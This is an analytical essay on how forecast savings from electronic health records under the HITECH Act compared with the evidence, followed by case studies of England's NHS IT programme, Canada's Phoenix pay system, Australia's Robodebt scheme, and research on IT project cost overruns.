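Someone who compares adoption with its starting level would credit the subsidy with $70 billion in savings in year 15, almost five times its true effect. By year 20 the subsidy adds no further savings, although EHRs still save $70 billion a year. The effect per user is the same in both columns, so better studies of hospitals would not remove the difference.

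The cost of the subsidy doesn't shrink in the same way. Hagen and Richmond noted that the government would be paying providers who would have bought a system anyway. In the example, 65% of the industry has bought a system and collected the subsidy by year 10, and more than half of those buyers would have bought one by then without it.

RAND had also estimated the benefits of a specific policy, which was the right figure for legislators to quote. In his testimony, Hillestad described a simulated subsidy that would pay doctors $1.50 per patient visit for three years. It would cost about $2 billion and produce benefits of about $16 billion over 15 years. That is an excellent return, but the benefits average only about $1 billion a year and equal about 2.5% of what RAND expected EHRs to save over the same period. Legislators instead quoted the much larger forecast for the technology.

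### The 2008 campaign and the HITECH Act

In his health plan for the 2008 presidential election, Barack Obama cited the larger estimate, RAND's $77 billion, and promised to spend $10 billion a year for five years to move the country to electronic records. The budget office's critique had been public for about six months by the election.

In February 2009, weeks after Obama took office, Congress passed an economic stimulus package that included the HITECH Act, short for Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health. The act paid doctors and hospitals that could show they were making "meaningful use" of an electronic health record (EHR). A summary of the January bill by staff of the House Committees on Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Science and Technology (2009) put the payments at $40,000 to $65,000 per doctor.

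RAND had accused the budget office of avoiding a forecast, and the office now had to make one. It estimated that Medicare and Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, would spend $32.7 billion under the act between 2009 and 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act*. It expected wider use of EHRs to save the two programmes about $12.5 billion, or 38 cents for each dollar spent, leaving a net cost of around $20 billion.

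The agency's forecast of adoption included the counterfactual that RAND's had lacked. The first column shows the position in 2006, from Hagen and Richmond.

| Share using a comprehensive EHR | 2006 | 2019 without the act | 2019 with the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 12% | 65% | 90% |
| Hospitals | 11% | 45% | 70% |

The act would therefore raise adoption by 25 percentage points in each group. But the Health Policy Institute of Ohio (2009) quotes a summary from the House Ways and Means Committee, which supported the act, saying that about 90% of doctors and 70% of hospitals would be using EHRs within a decade "as a result of this legislation". On the budget office's figures, most of those doctors and hospitals would have been using them without the act.

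CBO forecast that the act would reduce total health spending by about 0.3% between 2011 and 2019. RAND's average saving of $42 billion a year was about 2.1% of the $2 trillion in national health spending at the time, or seven times as much. A good part of that gap comes from the increase in adoption that each forecast measured. RAND's was roughly 70 percentage points, while CBO's was the 25 points that the act was expected to add. Scaling RAND's figure down in proportion gives a saving of about 0.75%, which is still more than twice CBO's forecast. CBO evidently expected each new user to save less, and it also allowed for extra spending when an EHR prompted doctors to provide recommended care they would otherwise have missed. The comparison is rough, because the two forecasts covered different years and defined an EHR differently.

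Saving 0.3% of a $2 trillion budget would still have been worthwhile. It comes to $6 billion a year, or $54 billion over the nine years, and health spending was growing. Someone who accepted the official forecast could reasonably have supported the act without believing RAND's number. But each additional user would have been expensive. If every doctor using an EHR in 2019 had collected the payment, the government would have paid 90 doctors for every 25 it persuaded to adopt one, or about $144,000 to $234,000 per additional doctor.

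## What electronic medical records did to costs, 2009 to 2026

American hospitals adopted electronic health records (EHRs) faster than the official forecast, and doctors roughly matched it. CBO had expected the HITECH Act to bring 70% of hospitals and 90% of doctors onto a qualifying system by 2019. By 2014, 97% of hospitals that reported their status had a certified system, according to a research review, *The Impact of Healthcare IT on Clinical Quality, Productivity and Workers* (Bronsoler, Doyle and Van Reenen, 2021). By 2024 the share was more than 99%, according to Healthcare Innovation's *ONC*, and 91% of office-based doctors had an EHR, according to *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026).

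The final cost of the subsidy is less certain. CBO had forecast about $30 billion. Later descriptions of the programme range from $20 billion to around $30 billion, but these are round budget figures, not audited totals.

It is also unclear how much of the adoption the payments caused. AONL's *Study* (2017), a news item from an association of nurse leaders, reports that adoption among eligible hospitals rose by 3.2% a year before the payments began and 14.2% a year afterwards. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, describes a more cautious estimate by the economist David Dranove and colleagues. The share of independent hospitals with at least one of two advanced functions rose from 48% in 2008 to 77% in 2011, and they estimated that it would have reached 67% without the act. By that estimate, the act accounted for 10 of the 29 percentage points, or about a third of the increase.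 Its effect may have grown later, since the payments only started in 2011.

The forecast of savings is much harder to check. CBO expected the act to lower health spending by about 0.3% between 2011 and 2019, a change too small to detect in national totals that grow by several percent a year. CBO also expected the effect to fade, because it thought nearly everyone would have an EHR within 25 years anyway. Researchers have had to test whether EHRs save money by comparing hospitals, practices and regions that adopted them at different times.

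### Hospital bills and hospital costs

Agha (2011), in *Essays on Health Economics and Technology Adoption*, used Medicare claims for 2.5 million admissions to about 3,900 hospitals between 1998 and 2005. Agha compared each hospital's patients before and after it bought a system, allowing for trends that differed by state, hospital size, and whether the hospital eventually adopted one. Billed charges rose by 1.3% after adoption, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.03% to a rise of 2.6%, which almost rules out an early saving. When Agha let the effect change over time, the estimated increase after three years was 0.8%, which could have been chance. No savings had appeared five years after adoption. Bronsoler and colleagues report that in the version published in 2014, spending climbed for four years and ended 4% higher.

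Those figures describe what hospitals billed. Dranove, Forman and colleagues (2012), in *The Trillion Dollar Conundrum*, studied what hospitals spent, using the cost reports that up to 3,653 of them filed with Medicare between 1996 and 2009. On average, adopting an EHR did not lower a hospital's operating costs, and in many versions of the analysis it raised them. The average concealed a large difference between places:

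| Location of hospital | Change in operating costs |
|---|---|
| Area with many IT workers, basic system | −3.4% from three years after adoption |
| Area with many IT workers, advanced system | −2.2% from three years after adoption (weaker evidence) |
| Other areas | Up to +4%, and still higher after six years |

A basic system stored test results and other patient data, gave advice on treatment, or replaced paper order forms. An advanced one required doctors to type in their own orders or notes. The hospitals' accounts include the purchase price of the systems, spread over several years, so the reductions are net savings.

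Part of the benefit came from a local supply of workers with hospital IT experience. Having many IT workers in other industries did not seem to help. But costs still fell faster in IT-rich areas after the researchers controlled for the supply of hospital IT workers, so these areas had other advantages too. El Camino Hospital, a community hospital near Silicon Valley, could hire administrators who knew how to run such a project. Hospitals around Milwaukee had early help from Epic, the largest EHR company, which is based 90 minutes away in Madison. Hospitals with their own software experience also had a smaller initial rise in costs from an advanced system, but inexperienced hospitals caught up within three years.

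Hospitals in technology centres may have been getting more efficient for other reasons. To account for this, Dranove and colleagues also predicted adoption from a hospital's distance to EHR vendors and from the choices of sister hospitals in other cities, neither of which should affect its costs directly. These estimates were less precise but also showed costs jumping at adoption and easing later.

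### The largest items in RAND's forecast

Shorter hospital stays made up 45% of the $77 billion a year in savings that RAND forecast in 2005. That estimate came from three hospitals that had shortened stays by an average of about 15%, which would take a full day off a seven-day stay. The average stay in Agha's data was seven days, and the effect of adoption was between an hour less and an hour more, or 0.6% either way.

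Nurses' administrative time made up another 18%. Furukawa, Raghu and Shao (2010), cited by Dranove and colleagues, found that nursing hours per patient day rose by 15–26% after California hospitals adopted EHRs, and costs per discharge in the wards concerned rose by 6–10%. The study doesn't prove that the extra hours went into data entry, and hospitals that were hiring nurses may also have been the ones buying computers. Even so, hours and costs rose where RAND had expected a saving.

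RAND could fairly reply that these early systems were less capable than those in its model. The forecast held up better on smaller items. Typing up doctors' notes made up only 2% of the forecast savings, and medical transcriptionists' employment and relative wages have since fallen, according to Bronsoler and colleagues. Paper charts made up another 5%. When Kaiser Permanente, a large health system, closed its chart rooms, it had to find other jobs for the staff, so the closures freed labour but did not necessarily save money.

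### Doctors' offices and Medicare patients

The best evidence on doctors' offices comes from Massachusetts, where a non-profit paid for EHRs and help using them in three communities. *Effect of Electronic Health Records on Health Care Costs* (Adler-Milstein, Salzberg and Franz, 2013) compared insurance claims for 47,979 patients there with claims for 130,603 patients in six similar communities that had applied for the programme but not been chosen.

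Outpatient costs grew more slowly. The projected saving was $4.69 per patient per month, or about 3%, and roughly a third of it came from fewer or cheaper scans. Total costs, including hospital care, showed no clear change. Julia Adler-Milstein told Medical Xpress in *Electronic health records slow the rise of healthcare costs* (2013) that costs had risen more slowly rather than fallen.

The 3% does not subtract the cost of adopting EHRs. According to AJMC's *EHRs Show Mixed Results on Cost Reduction Effects*, it would take seven years of such savings to recover five years of adoption costs. The savings also went to insurers, not to the practices. Adler-Milstein and colleagues warned that the result might be a best case, because these communities wanted EHRs and had unusual support. A companion study of Medicaid patients in the same communities found that the direction of the effect varied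 between them and "the net effect was minimal", as quoted in HealthExec's *Study*.

*Meaningful Use of Electronic Health Records and Medicare Expenditures* compared regional health care markets between 2010 and 2013, a period that included the first years of the HITECH payments. Medicare spending on patients with any of four chronic conditions fell more where EHR use grew faster. The researchers estimated savings of $3.8 billion over the four years, even though spending on laboratory tests rose.

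That is more than the roughly $0.9 billion that CBO had expected the act to save Medicare by the end of 2013. But the study's figure includes savings from all new EHR adoption, while CBO's includes only savings from adoption that the act would cause. If the act caused about a third of the new adoption, as Dranove's estimate for independent hospitals suggests, its share of the savings would be about $1.3 billion, which is close to CBO's forecast. CBO expected the government to pay almost $18 billion in incentives over the same period.

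The study deserves some caution, mainly because regions where doctors and hospitals computerised quickly may have been cutting costs in other ways at the same time. The researchers also prepared it for the federal office that promotes EHRs, though that doesn't make it wrong.

### Later hospital samples

The most favourable large study of hospitals is also one of the weakest in design. *Association of Electronic Health Records With Cost Savings in a National Sample* (Kazley and colleagues, 2014) examined about 5 million admissions to 550 hospitals in 2009. After adjustment for differences in patients and hospitals, an admission cost $731 (9.66%) less in the 104 hospitals with advanced EHRs. The comparison left out the costs of buying and running the systems.

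The study covers a single year, so it can't show whether those 104 hospitals were already cheaper before they computerised. It seems quite likely that they were. Patients stayed 4.1 days in both groups, and the hospitals with advanced EHRs employed slightly more nurses per admission, so it is hard to see how the software could have saved nearly a tenth of the cost of an admission. The 5 million patients also make the result look firmer than it is, because the comparison is between 104 hospitals and 446 others.

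*Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* (Murphy, Wang and Boland, 2020) examined whether hospitals that used their EHRs more than the government required did better on spending, safety and patient satisfaction. It covered 2,362 hospitals in 2016, when almost all hospitals had an EHR. The results were mixed, and differed between hospitals with low, middling and high scores.

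Bronsoler and colleagues screened 975 papers for their 2021 review and summarised 65 in detail. They write in the abstract that medical computing "lowers healthcare costs", though modestly so far. In the section on costs, however, they conclude that adoption tends to raise costs, at least in the first years, and that the evidence on spending is more mixed than the evidence on patients' health.

Newer data may not settle the matter, because more than 99% of hospitals use EHRs and almost none are left to compare them with. Researchers can still study particular features, or better and worse ways of using EHRs, but they have mostly lost the chance to measure the effect of having one at all.

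### More complete billing

An EHR can raise a hospital's income without changing the care it gives. American insurers pay more for patients with more problems or more serious ones, and software makes those problems easier to record. Economists call the result higher **coding intensity**, meaning that hospitals bill for more complex care for the same set of patients.

In a hypothetical example, a clinic installs an electronic medical record system that saves staff time and reminds doctors to record everything they did. The insurer pays $100 for a routine visit and $150 for a complex one.

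| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Visits billed as complex | 200 | 300 |
| Clinic's costs | $100,000 | $97,000 |
| Insurer's payments | $110,000 | $115,000 |
| Clinic's surplus | $10,000 | $18,000 |

An economist who studied the clinic's accounts would report a 3% saving, and one who studied the insurer's claims would report a 4.5% increase. Both would be right, because the clinic frees $3,000 worth of resources and another $5,000 is a transfer from the insurer. This may partly explain why Dranove and colleagues found savings in some hospitals' costs while Agha found none in hospital bills. Agha mentions better billing as a possible explanation for the 1.3% rise.

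CBO had foreseen part of this. Medicare doesn't lower its standard rates when a hospital becomes cheaper to run, so CBO expected Medicare to save only when patients used fewer services. It expected private insurers and state Medicaid programmes to bargain for a share of hospitals' other savings.

Some of the extra billing is fair, unlike billing that records patients as sicker than they are. James Budd, an optometrist in Pennsylvania, told Review of Optometry (*EHRs Cut Health Care Costs a Bit*) that his earnings per exam rose after he bought an EHR because he had been "under-billing in the past". His insurers would then be paying more, but for work they should already have been paying for.

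Evidence is mixed on how common this is. Ganju and colleagues (2021), as described by Bronsoler and colleagues, studied hospitals in four states between 2004 and 2013. After hospitals introduced electronic ordering, their patients appeared sicker on paper, but only in hospitals outside a Medicare programme that audits hospitals for inflated bills. If the new records were just more accurate, the audited hospitals should have shown the same change, unless fear of auditors also led them to leave out genuine diagnoses.

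By contrast, Adler-Milstein and Jha (2014) found no significant effect on recorded severity or Medicare payments, although they had only four years of data. Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, found that California hospitals with more IT recorded a less complex mix of cases. EHRs probably did raise coding intensity in some hospitals where nobody was checking the coding. The studies don't support a claim that it rose everywhere, or that the increase explains most of the missing savings.

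### More tests

RAND expected doctors to order fewer tests once they could see earlier results. In 2012, Danny McCormick and colleagues reported that doctors who could see results electronically ordered more tests, based on a 2008 national survey of 1,187 office-based doctors that covered more than 28,000 visits, according to PBS's *Study Challenges Electronic Health Records Savings*. Doctors who could view scan results on a computer ordered scans at 18% of visits, about 40% more often than other doctors (12.9%). Doctors who could see laboratory results electronically also ordered more blood tests.

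Supporters of EHRs objected. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Does Health IT Reduce Costs or Not?* argued that the number of tests is the wrong measure of cost-effective care, since a doctor who knows more about a patient may have good reason to order a test. Farzad Mostashari, who ran the federal office promoting EHRs, cited reviews of the evidence that found less waste. According to Remapping Debate's *What about bending the quality curve?*, several independent researchers replied that many favourable studies came from a few leading institutions with customised systems. RAND's forecast had the same weakness.

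Dranove and colleagues raise the more serious objection that McCormick's team did not account for unmeasured differences between the doctors. For example, a doctor who orders many scans has more reason to buy software for viewing them. *Electronic Health Records and the Frequency of Diagnostic Test Orders* (2017) found the same pattern in newer national data, but it also compared doctors with and without EHRs, so it could not rule out such differences.

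Agha's study is more convincing here because it follows the same hospitals over time. Spending on tests and scans rose 1.6% after adoption, or about $160 per patient. Patients received more electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's rhythm), and the share who had two or more within 30 days was 0.9 percentage points higher three years after adoption. Doctors told Agha that a repeat test is more useful when they can easily compare it with the last one. This is a form of induced demand, because ordering a test and following up the result had become easier.

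In Massachusetts, however, spending on scans fell. An EHR seems able to increase or reduce scans, depending on whether it mainly makes them easier to order or mainly shows doctors what others have already done. Sharing records between organisations should help doctors avoid repeating work, and a 2018 review by Menachemi and colleagues, covering 24 articles, found that it tended to reduce duplicate procedures and scans. The software alone almost certainly doesn't account for the full 40% difference in McCormick's survey.

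### Time at the screen

Doctors, often the most highly paid people in the room, often have to enter all this information themselves. Bhargava and Mishra (2014), whose work Bronsoler and colleagues review, followed 87 doctors at 12 clinics as they adopted an EHR. After the initial disruption, specialists in internal medicine did about 1% more billable work than before, but paediatricians did 2% less and family doctors 5% less, which is equivalent to one fewer patient a day for a family doctor who sees 20.

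The researchers thought the specialties differed because internists mostly read information that others have entered, while family doctors and paediatricians enter a lot of it themselves. A forecaster who had timed only the internists would have wrongly predicted a gain for the other doctors too.

Dranove and colleagues describe a similar mismatch at a large teaching hospital. Its IT staff designed the records for the severely ill patients at the main site. Doctors at the satellite clinics had to click through many screens for routine problems while the patient waited. They also spent extra time tidying up records after emergencies because nobody had been assigned that task. At another hospital, eye doctors could not find a good way to put their drawings into the new system.

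This kind of cost is easy to miss because the doctor's salary stays the same and the accounts show no new expense. Instead, the doctor sees fewer patients or works a longer day.

### Gains in safety and quality

EHRs have a better record on patients' health than on costs, although Agha found little improvement in health either. Deaths within a year, complications and readmissions barely changed. Recorded drug errors and reactions rose slightly, perhaps because hospitals with computers record them more often. The estimate for deaths was imprecise. Adoption could have prevented up to four deaths per 1,000 patients or caused up to three, and preventing close to four would probably justify a 1.3% rise in spending.

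Later studies found gains for particular groups. Bronsoler and colleagues report these among others:

- Miller and Tucker (2011) studied American births between 1995 and 2006, and estimated that a 10% increase in EHR adoption reduced deaths of newborn babies by 3%.
- McCullough and colleagues (2016) found fewer deaths among patients with pneumonia or heart failure, but only in the sickest 30–40%.
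- Lin and colleagues (2018) found that additional EHR features reduced deaths among Medicare patients after several years of use.
- Ganju and colleagues (2020) found that software that advises on treatment narrowed a racial gap in diabetes care, because more black patients had surgery to save a limb instead of an amputation.

*Physician EHR adoption and potentially preventable hospital admissions among Medicare beneficiaries* (Lammers, McLaughlin and Barna, 2016) found that places where more doctors had EHRs also had fewer hospital admissions for some conditions. *Will Meaningful Use Electronic Medical Records Reduce Hospital Costs?* attributes fewer harmful drug events in Florida hospitals, and lower costs from those events, to the functions that check prescriptions.

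These studies can't randomly assign hospitals to use EHRs, and a result found only among the sickest patients could be due to chance if many groups were examined. Still, it makes sense that shared, legible records would matter most when many people treat one very ill patient. If that is right, much of the benefit of EHRs has been better care, as RAND's researchers had said might happen.

### RAND's reassessment

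In January 2013, Arthur Kellermann and Spencer Jones, who had not written RAND's original forecast, revisited it for RAND and concluded that the savings had not occurred. RAND's *More Changes in Health Care Needed to Fulfill Promise of Health Information* (2013) says the evidence on safety and efficiency was mixed, and notes that annual national health spending had grown by $800 billion since the forecast.

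We can learn almost nothing about the effect of EHRs from that last figure, because it doesn't include a comparison with what costs would have been without them. The rise was ten times the forecast saving of $81 billion, including safety, so the full saving could have occurred without being noticeable.

Kellermann and Jones (2013) blamed the failure to achieve the predicted benefits on slow adoption, systems that were hard to use and could not exchange records, and providers that had not reorganised their work. Most doctors still earned more by providing more care, so they had little reason to use EHRs to cut costs. In *What It Will Take to Achieve the As-Yet-Unfulfilled Promises of Health Information*, a set of slides on the paper, Kellermann and Jones compared EHRs to frequent flier cards, which work with one company, when patients needed something more like a bank card. They wrote that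 the failure was "not because of shortcomings in" their colleagues' 2005 analysis, and that the predicted benefits "should be realized as well" once the analysis's preconditions were met.

In 2005 RAND left out studies that found no savings, on the grounds that those providers had used the technology badly or were not yet using it well. In 2013 Kellermann and Jones explained the missing national savings in the same way, partly repeating the assumption that had weakened the 2005 forecast. If savings are the only proof that a hospital has used its EHR well, no result could count against the forecast.

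Their explanation is only partly circular, because they named conditions that can be checked without looking at savings. The first was adoption. They reported that 40% of doctors and 27% of hospitals had at least a basic EHR. Slow adoption was a reasonable excuse at those levels, but for hospitals it stopped being one within a few years.

Reorganised work and skilled staff do seem to matter. Besides the evidence from hospitals in IT-rich areas, Bronsoler and colleagues cite a study of 304 New York nursing homes, where EHRs raised productivity by about 1% on average and by more in homes that involved staff in decisions and problem-solving. But Murphy and colleagues found no consistent benefit in hospitals that used their EHRs more heavily than the rules required.

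The other two conditions remain largely unmet. Most providers in 2021 still earned more by providing more care. Three companies held over 65% of the EHR market and had an incentive to make it difficult to switch systems or share records, though Congress passed a law against such obstruction in 2016. Kellermann and Jones may therefore be right that connected records and different payment rules would produce further savings, but those savings might not reach the amount RAND forecast.

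Hospitals in IT-rich areas give a rough idea of the gap between forecast and actual savings. RAND expected at least $52 billion of its $77 billion in savings to come from hospitals, which take about 30% of American health spending, or $600 billion of the $2 trillion at the time. It assumed that adoption would rise by roughly 70 percentage points, so each new adopter would have had to cut its costs by about 12% to reach that figure. Hospitals in IT-rich areas, where skilled help was plentiful, saved 3.4% with a basic system, or perhaps 4.4% before the cost of the system, which Dranove and colleagues put at around 1% of a provider's spending. The realization ratio was therefore about a third in favourable conditions. It was below zero in the rest of the country, where hospitals' costs rose.

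## Government computer projects and the cost of putting them in place, 2002 to 2026

The United States subsidised electronic records and let hospitals choose their own systems. England's government bought them centrally, as part of a much larger programme. Official auditors examined that programme, as they do many public computer projects, so outsiders can often see whether the promised savings appeared. In the worst cases, implementation costs, including output lost during the change, were as large as the savings or larger.

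### England's National Programme for IT

The Department of Health launched the National Programme for IT in 2002. It was supposed to give every patient an electronic care record by 2010. It also included a broadband network, email, appointment booking and digital storage for X-rays.

Nobody can calculate a realization ratio, because there was no original overall forecast. *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found that the department had never set a comprehensive baseline. The business cases for the regional contracts for care records contained no formal projections of financial benefits.

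Auditors estimated the total cost at £12.7 billion in 2008 and £11.4 billion in 2011. The department's 2013 figure was lower, at £9.8 billion, but this was hardly a saving, because the department was buying fewer systems. It had also left out the future costs of Lorenzo, the delayed records software for the North, Midlands and East, while it renegotiated the contract.

The Department of Health's *Final benefits statement* (2013) gives costs and benefits for each component. The table groups some components and uses 2004–05 prices.

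| Component | Cost to March 2012 | Benefit to March 2012 | Forecast lifetime cost | Forecast lifetime benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local care records | £3,470m | £527m | £5,428m | £5,834m |
| X-ray and scan storage | £924m | £905m | £1,022m | £1,075m |
| Appointment booking (Choose and Book) | £281m | £821m | £312m | £1,185m |
| Electronic prescriptions and summary records | £502m | £17m | £598m | £919m |
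| Email (NHSmail) | £238m | £278m | £296m | £348m |
| Networks and other infrastructure | £1,890m | £1,110m | £2,127m | £1,327m |
| **Total** | **£7,304m** | **£3,657m** | **£9,784m** | **£10,689m** |

After ten years the programme had returned 50p for each pound spent. The department still expected the programme's benefits to eventually exceed its costs by about £0.9 billion, but that depended on the care records producing eleven times the benefits they had produced so far. If the records' benefits fell 16% short of their lifetime forecast, the programme would lose money.

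The early benefits of the care records came mostly from better use of clerical staff and from maintenance fees that hospitals no longer paid. The department expected future benefits from fewer harmful errors, lower drug spending and shorter hospital stays. RAND had expected savings from the same improvements in 2005, but American hospitals had not achieved the shorter stays.

The department made a defence similar to the J-curve argument, citing foreign health systems that had taken up to seven years to see significant benefits. That was reasonable for newly installed systems, but many hospitals had no system. In *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), the National Audit Office reported that acute hospitals in the North, Midlands and East had received four of 97 planned systems in seven years. It judged that the £2.7 billion spent on care records up to then was not value for money.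 In 2013, it also noted that officials revisiting their benefit estimates had often just moved the benefits further into the future.

Amyas Morse, head of the audit office, blamed the department for "fundamentally underestimating the scale and complexity" of the change. Margaret Hodge, chair of the Commons Public Accounts Committee, blamed the design in the UK Parliament's *MPs report on the National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011), calling a one-size-fits-all system "a massive risk" that had proved unworkable. The government announced in September 2011 that it would break up the programme.

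### Canada's Phoenix pay system

In 2009 Canada's government set out to replace a 40-year-old payroll system that paid 290,000 employees, and to move the pay staff of 46 departments to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The budget was C$310 million, including C$155 million for the software, called Phoenix. The government expected to save about C$70 million a year from 2016–17, which would have repaid the cost in less than five years.

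The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) attributes most of the promised saving to a single assumption about how many employees' files a pay advisor could handle. Departments eliminated about 1,200 advisor positions, and the centre in Miramichi hired 460 advisors to handle pay for 184,000 employees. The last column below divides 184,000 by the number of files per advisor.

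| | Files per advisor | Advisors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before centralisation | 184 | 1,000 |
| Forecast after centralisation | 200 | 920 |
| Forecast with Phoenix | 400 | 460 |
| Actual, July 2015 | 150 | 1,227 |

Productivity fell because many experienced advisors did not move to Miramichi, and their replacements lacked training. The executives in charge knew this seven months before the launch. They did not hire more advisors or revise the forecast, and they still expected each advisor's workload to more than double once Phoenix launched. At the July 2015 pace, the centre would have needed slightly more advisors than the 1,200 positions the government had cut.

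The Phoenix software was also incomplete. In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, said it would cost C$274 million to build and introduce. The executives kept to C$155 million by removing or postponing more than 100 functions, including the one that processed retroactive pay. They cancelled the only pilot because the system had major defects and they had no time to reschedule it. Phoenix went live in two stages in February and April 2016. By June 2017 it had more than 494,500 outstanding pay requests, and errors in pay came to over C$520 million.

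The auditors called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight", because nobody independent of the project was advising the department's most senior official. In *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), the department, Public Services and Procurement Canada, attributes the failure to underestimating how hard it would be to change the software and centralise the staff at the same time. The two explanations are compatible, because an independent adviser could have pointed out that the first change had already made the second unsafe.

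Annual spending on the Phoenix pay system rose from C$751.0 million in 2022–23 to C$937.5 million in 2024–25, according to the Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2022–23* and *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25*. About C$166 million of the 2024–25 spending was for ordinary payroll work. The other C$771 million is eleven times the annual saving that the government had promised, and it excludes damages and the cost of a replacement. In 2025 a senior official put the total cost of fixing the payroll problems at more than C$5 billion, according to CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025).

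The spending has brought some improvement. By March 2026 the number of transactions waiting at the pay centre had fallen 65% from its 2018 peak, to 206,000, though 92,000 of those were more than a year old.

The government now plans to replace Phoenix with a commercial system called Dayforce. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports a preliminary cost estimate of more than C$4.2 billion, which excludes important costs of moving departments to the new system. Auditor General Karen Hogan called the estimate "rough" and expects the real cost to be higher, according to Global News.

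The auditors were fairly positive about how officials are managing the replacement, but two of their findings are worrying. After Phoenix, a consultant had advised the government to simplify its pay rules before buying another system. By September 2025 officials and unions had agreed on few simplifications, so the government was paying for custom software to handle the old rules. Officials also hadn't decided how to measure the savings that Dayforce is supposed to produce. Future auditors may have less information about Phoenix too, because the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing the system's costs, according to *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by the Public Service Alliance of Canada, a union.

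### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Phoenix failed to do work that the old system had done. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, worked as its designers intended, but its calculation of debts was wrong and unlawful.

The Department of Human Services began the Robodebt scheme in 2015 and looked for overpayments as far back as 2010–11. The scheme was part of a package of measures that the government expected to save A$1.5 billion over five years, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. Later budgets expanded it, and by the time it ended, the planned savings had reached A$4.7 billion, according to AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*. It saved A$406 million and cost A$971 million, a net loss of A$565 million. Even before costs, the realization ratio against the A$4.7 billion plan was only 0.09.

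The flaw was a method called income averaging. The tax office had records of people's annual income, but benefits depended on their income in each fortnight. The scheme spread the annual figure evenly across the fortnights and treated the difference from what people had reported as evidence of a debt.

Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight to someone with no earnings and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 a fortnight for the other 13.

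- Her income for the year is 13 × A$2,000 = A$26,000.
- Averaged over 26 fortnights, it is A$1,000 a fortnight.
- On that income she would have been entitled to A$500 − 0.5 × A$900 = A$50 a fortnight.
- The scheme would therefore bill her for 13 × A$450 = A$5,850.

Averaging a person's earnings can produce a discrepancy even when the person owes nothing. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings, but many people who receive unemployment benefits have just lost a job or work irregular hours. A forecaster who counts every discrepancy as money to recover will predict larger savings the less accurate the method is.

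Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about income averaging in 2017. In ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*, he recalls thinking at the time, "they can't possibly have done that". The scheme was under heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaging alone until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's financial regulator. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019.

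The government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or about A$2,000 each. It reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with them in 2020. The settlement figure includes refunds, cancelled debts and compensation, so adding it to the other sums would count some of the money twice.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on Robodebt in July 2023. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Prime Minister Albanese quoted its finding that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them about forecasts. It said that departments expecting to save money by enforcing benefit rules should document their assumptions and data, give them to the finance department to test, and state whether the proposal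 needs a change in the law. Either the finance department's test or the legal check might have stopped Robodebt before the government sent any bills.

### How typical such failures are

These three projects are famous because they went badly, so they are weak evidence of how often projects fail. Estimating the failure rate requires large samples that include successes.

*Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, by Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier of Oxford University, was published in Harvard Business Review in 2011. It compared budgets with actual costs for 1,471 IT projects, most of them run by American public agencies. The average cost overrun was 27%, but one project in six overran by an average of 200%.

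The sixth of projects that overran by an average of 200% account for more than the entire average overrun, since they alone add 33 percentage points to it. The other five-sixths must together have finished slightly under budget. Flyvbjerg's later figures, in the 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, show the same pattern with more extreme overruns. IT projects overran by 73% on average, and the 18% that overran by at least half did so by an average of 447%.

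In the invented example below, ten projects have budgets of £10 million each, and each produces benefits worth £12 million.

| Projects | Cost of each | Overrun | Net benefit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £9m | −10% | £3m |
| 6 | £10m | 0% | £2m |
| 1 | £40m | 300% | −£28m |
| **All ten** | **£127m in total** | **27% on average** | **−£7m in total** |

The average overrun was 27%, but no single project overran by close to that amount. Adding 27% to every budget would give nine managers money they didn't need, and the tenth would still run out. Nine of the ten projects were worth doing, yet the department lost money overall. If it had looked only at those nine, it would have concluded that its projects usually come in 3% under budget. If one of the on-budget projects had overrun as badly as the tenth, the average overrun would have risen to 57%.

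Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues examined the shape of the distribution in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), using 5,392 projects. They found that overruns follow a power law, in which very large values are much more common than under the familiar bell curve. For overruns above some minimum *m*:

- Share of these projects that overrun by more than *x* = (*m*/*x*)^*α*

If *α* is 1.5, for example, overruns above 400% are 35% as common as overruns above 200%. The smaller *α* is, the longer the tail. When *α* is 1 or less, the average never converges, because eventually a new project has an overrun large enough to shift it. The researchers suggest that extreme overruns happen because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one causes trouble in the rest.

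These samples include only projects whose owners kept usable records and shared them, and the size of an overrun depends on which budget the researcher starts from. Some failures also don't show up as cost overruns. The Phoenix executives stayed within their software budget by removing functions, so researchers who stopped collecting data at launch might have recorded a success. Even so, a forecaster can use the distribution of past overruns as a starting point for a new project, a method called reference class forecasting.

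### A public project that paid for itself

Most projects are not disasters, and even England's failed programme included some that worked. NHSmail gave health workers a secure national email service and replaced 1,482 local ones. By March 2012 it had cost £238 million and produced estimated benefits of £278 million. It had already delivered four-fifths of its forecast lifetime benefits, compared with about 2% for London's care records.

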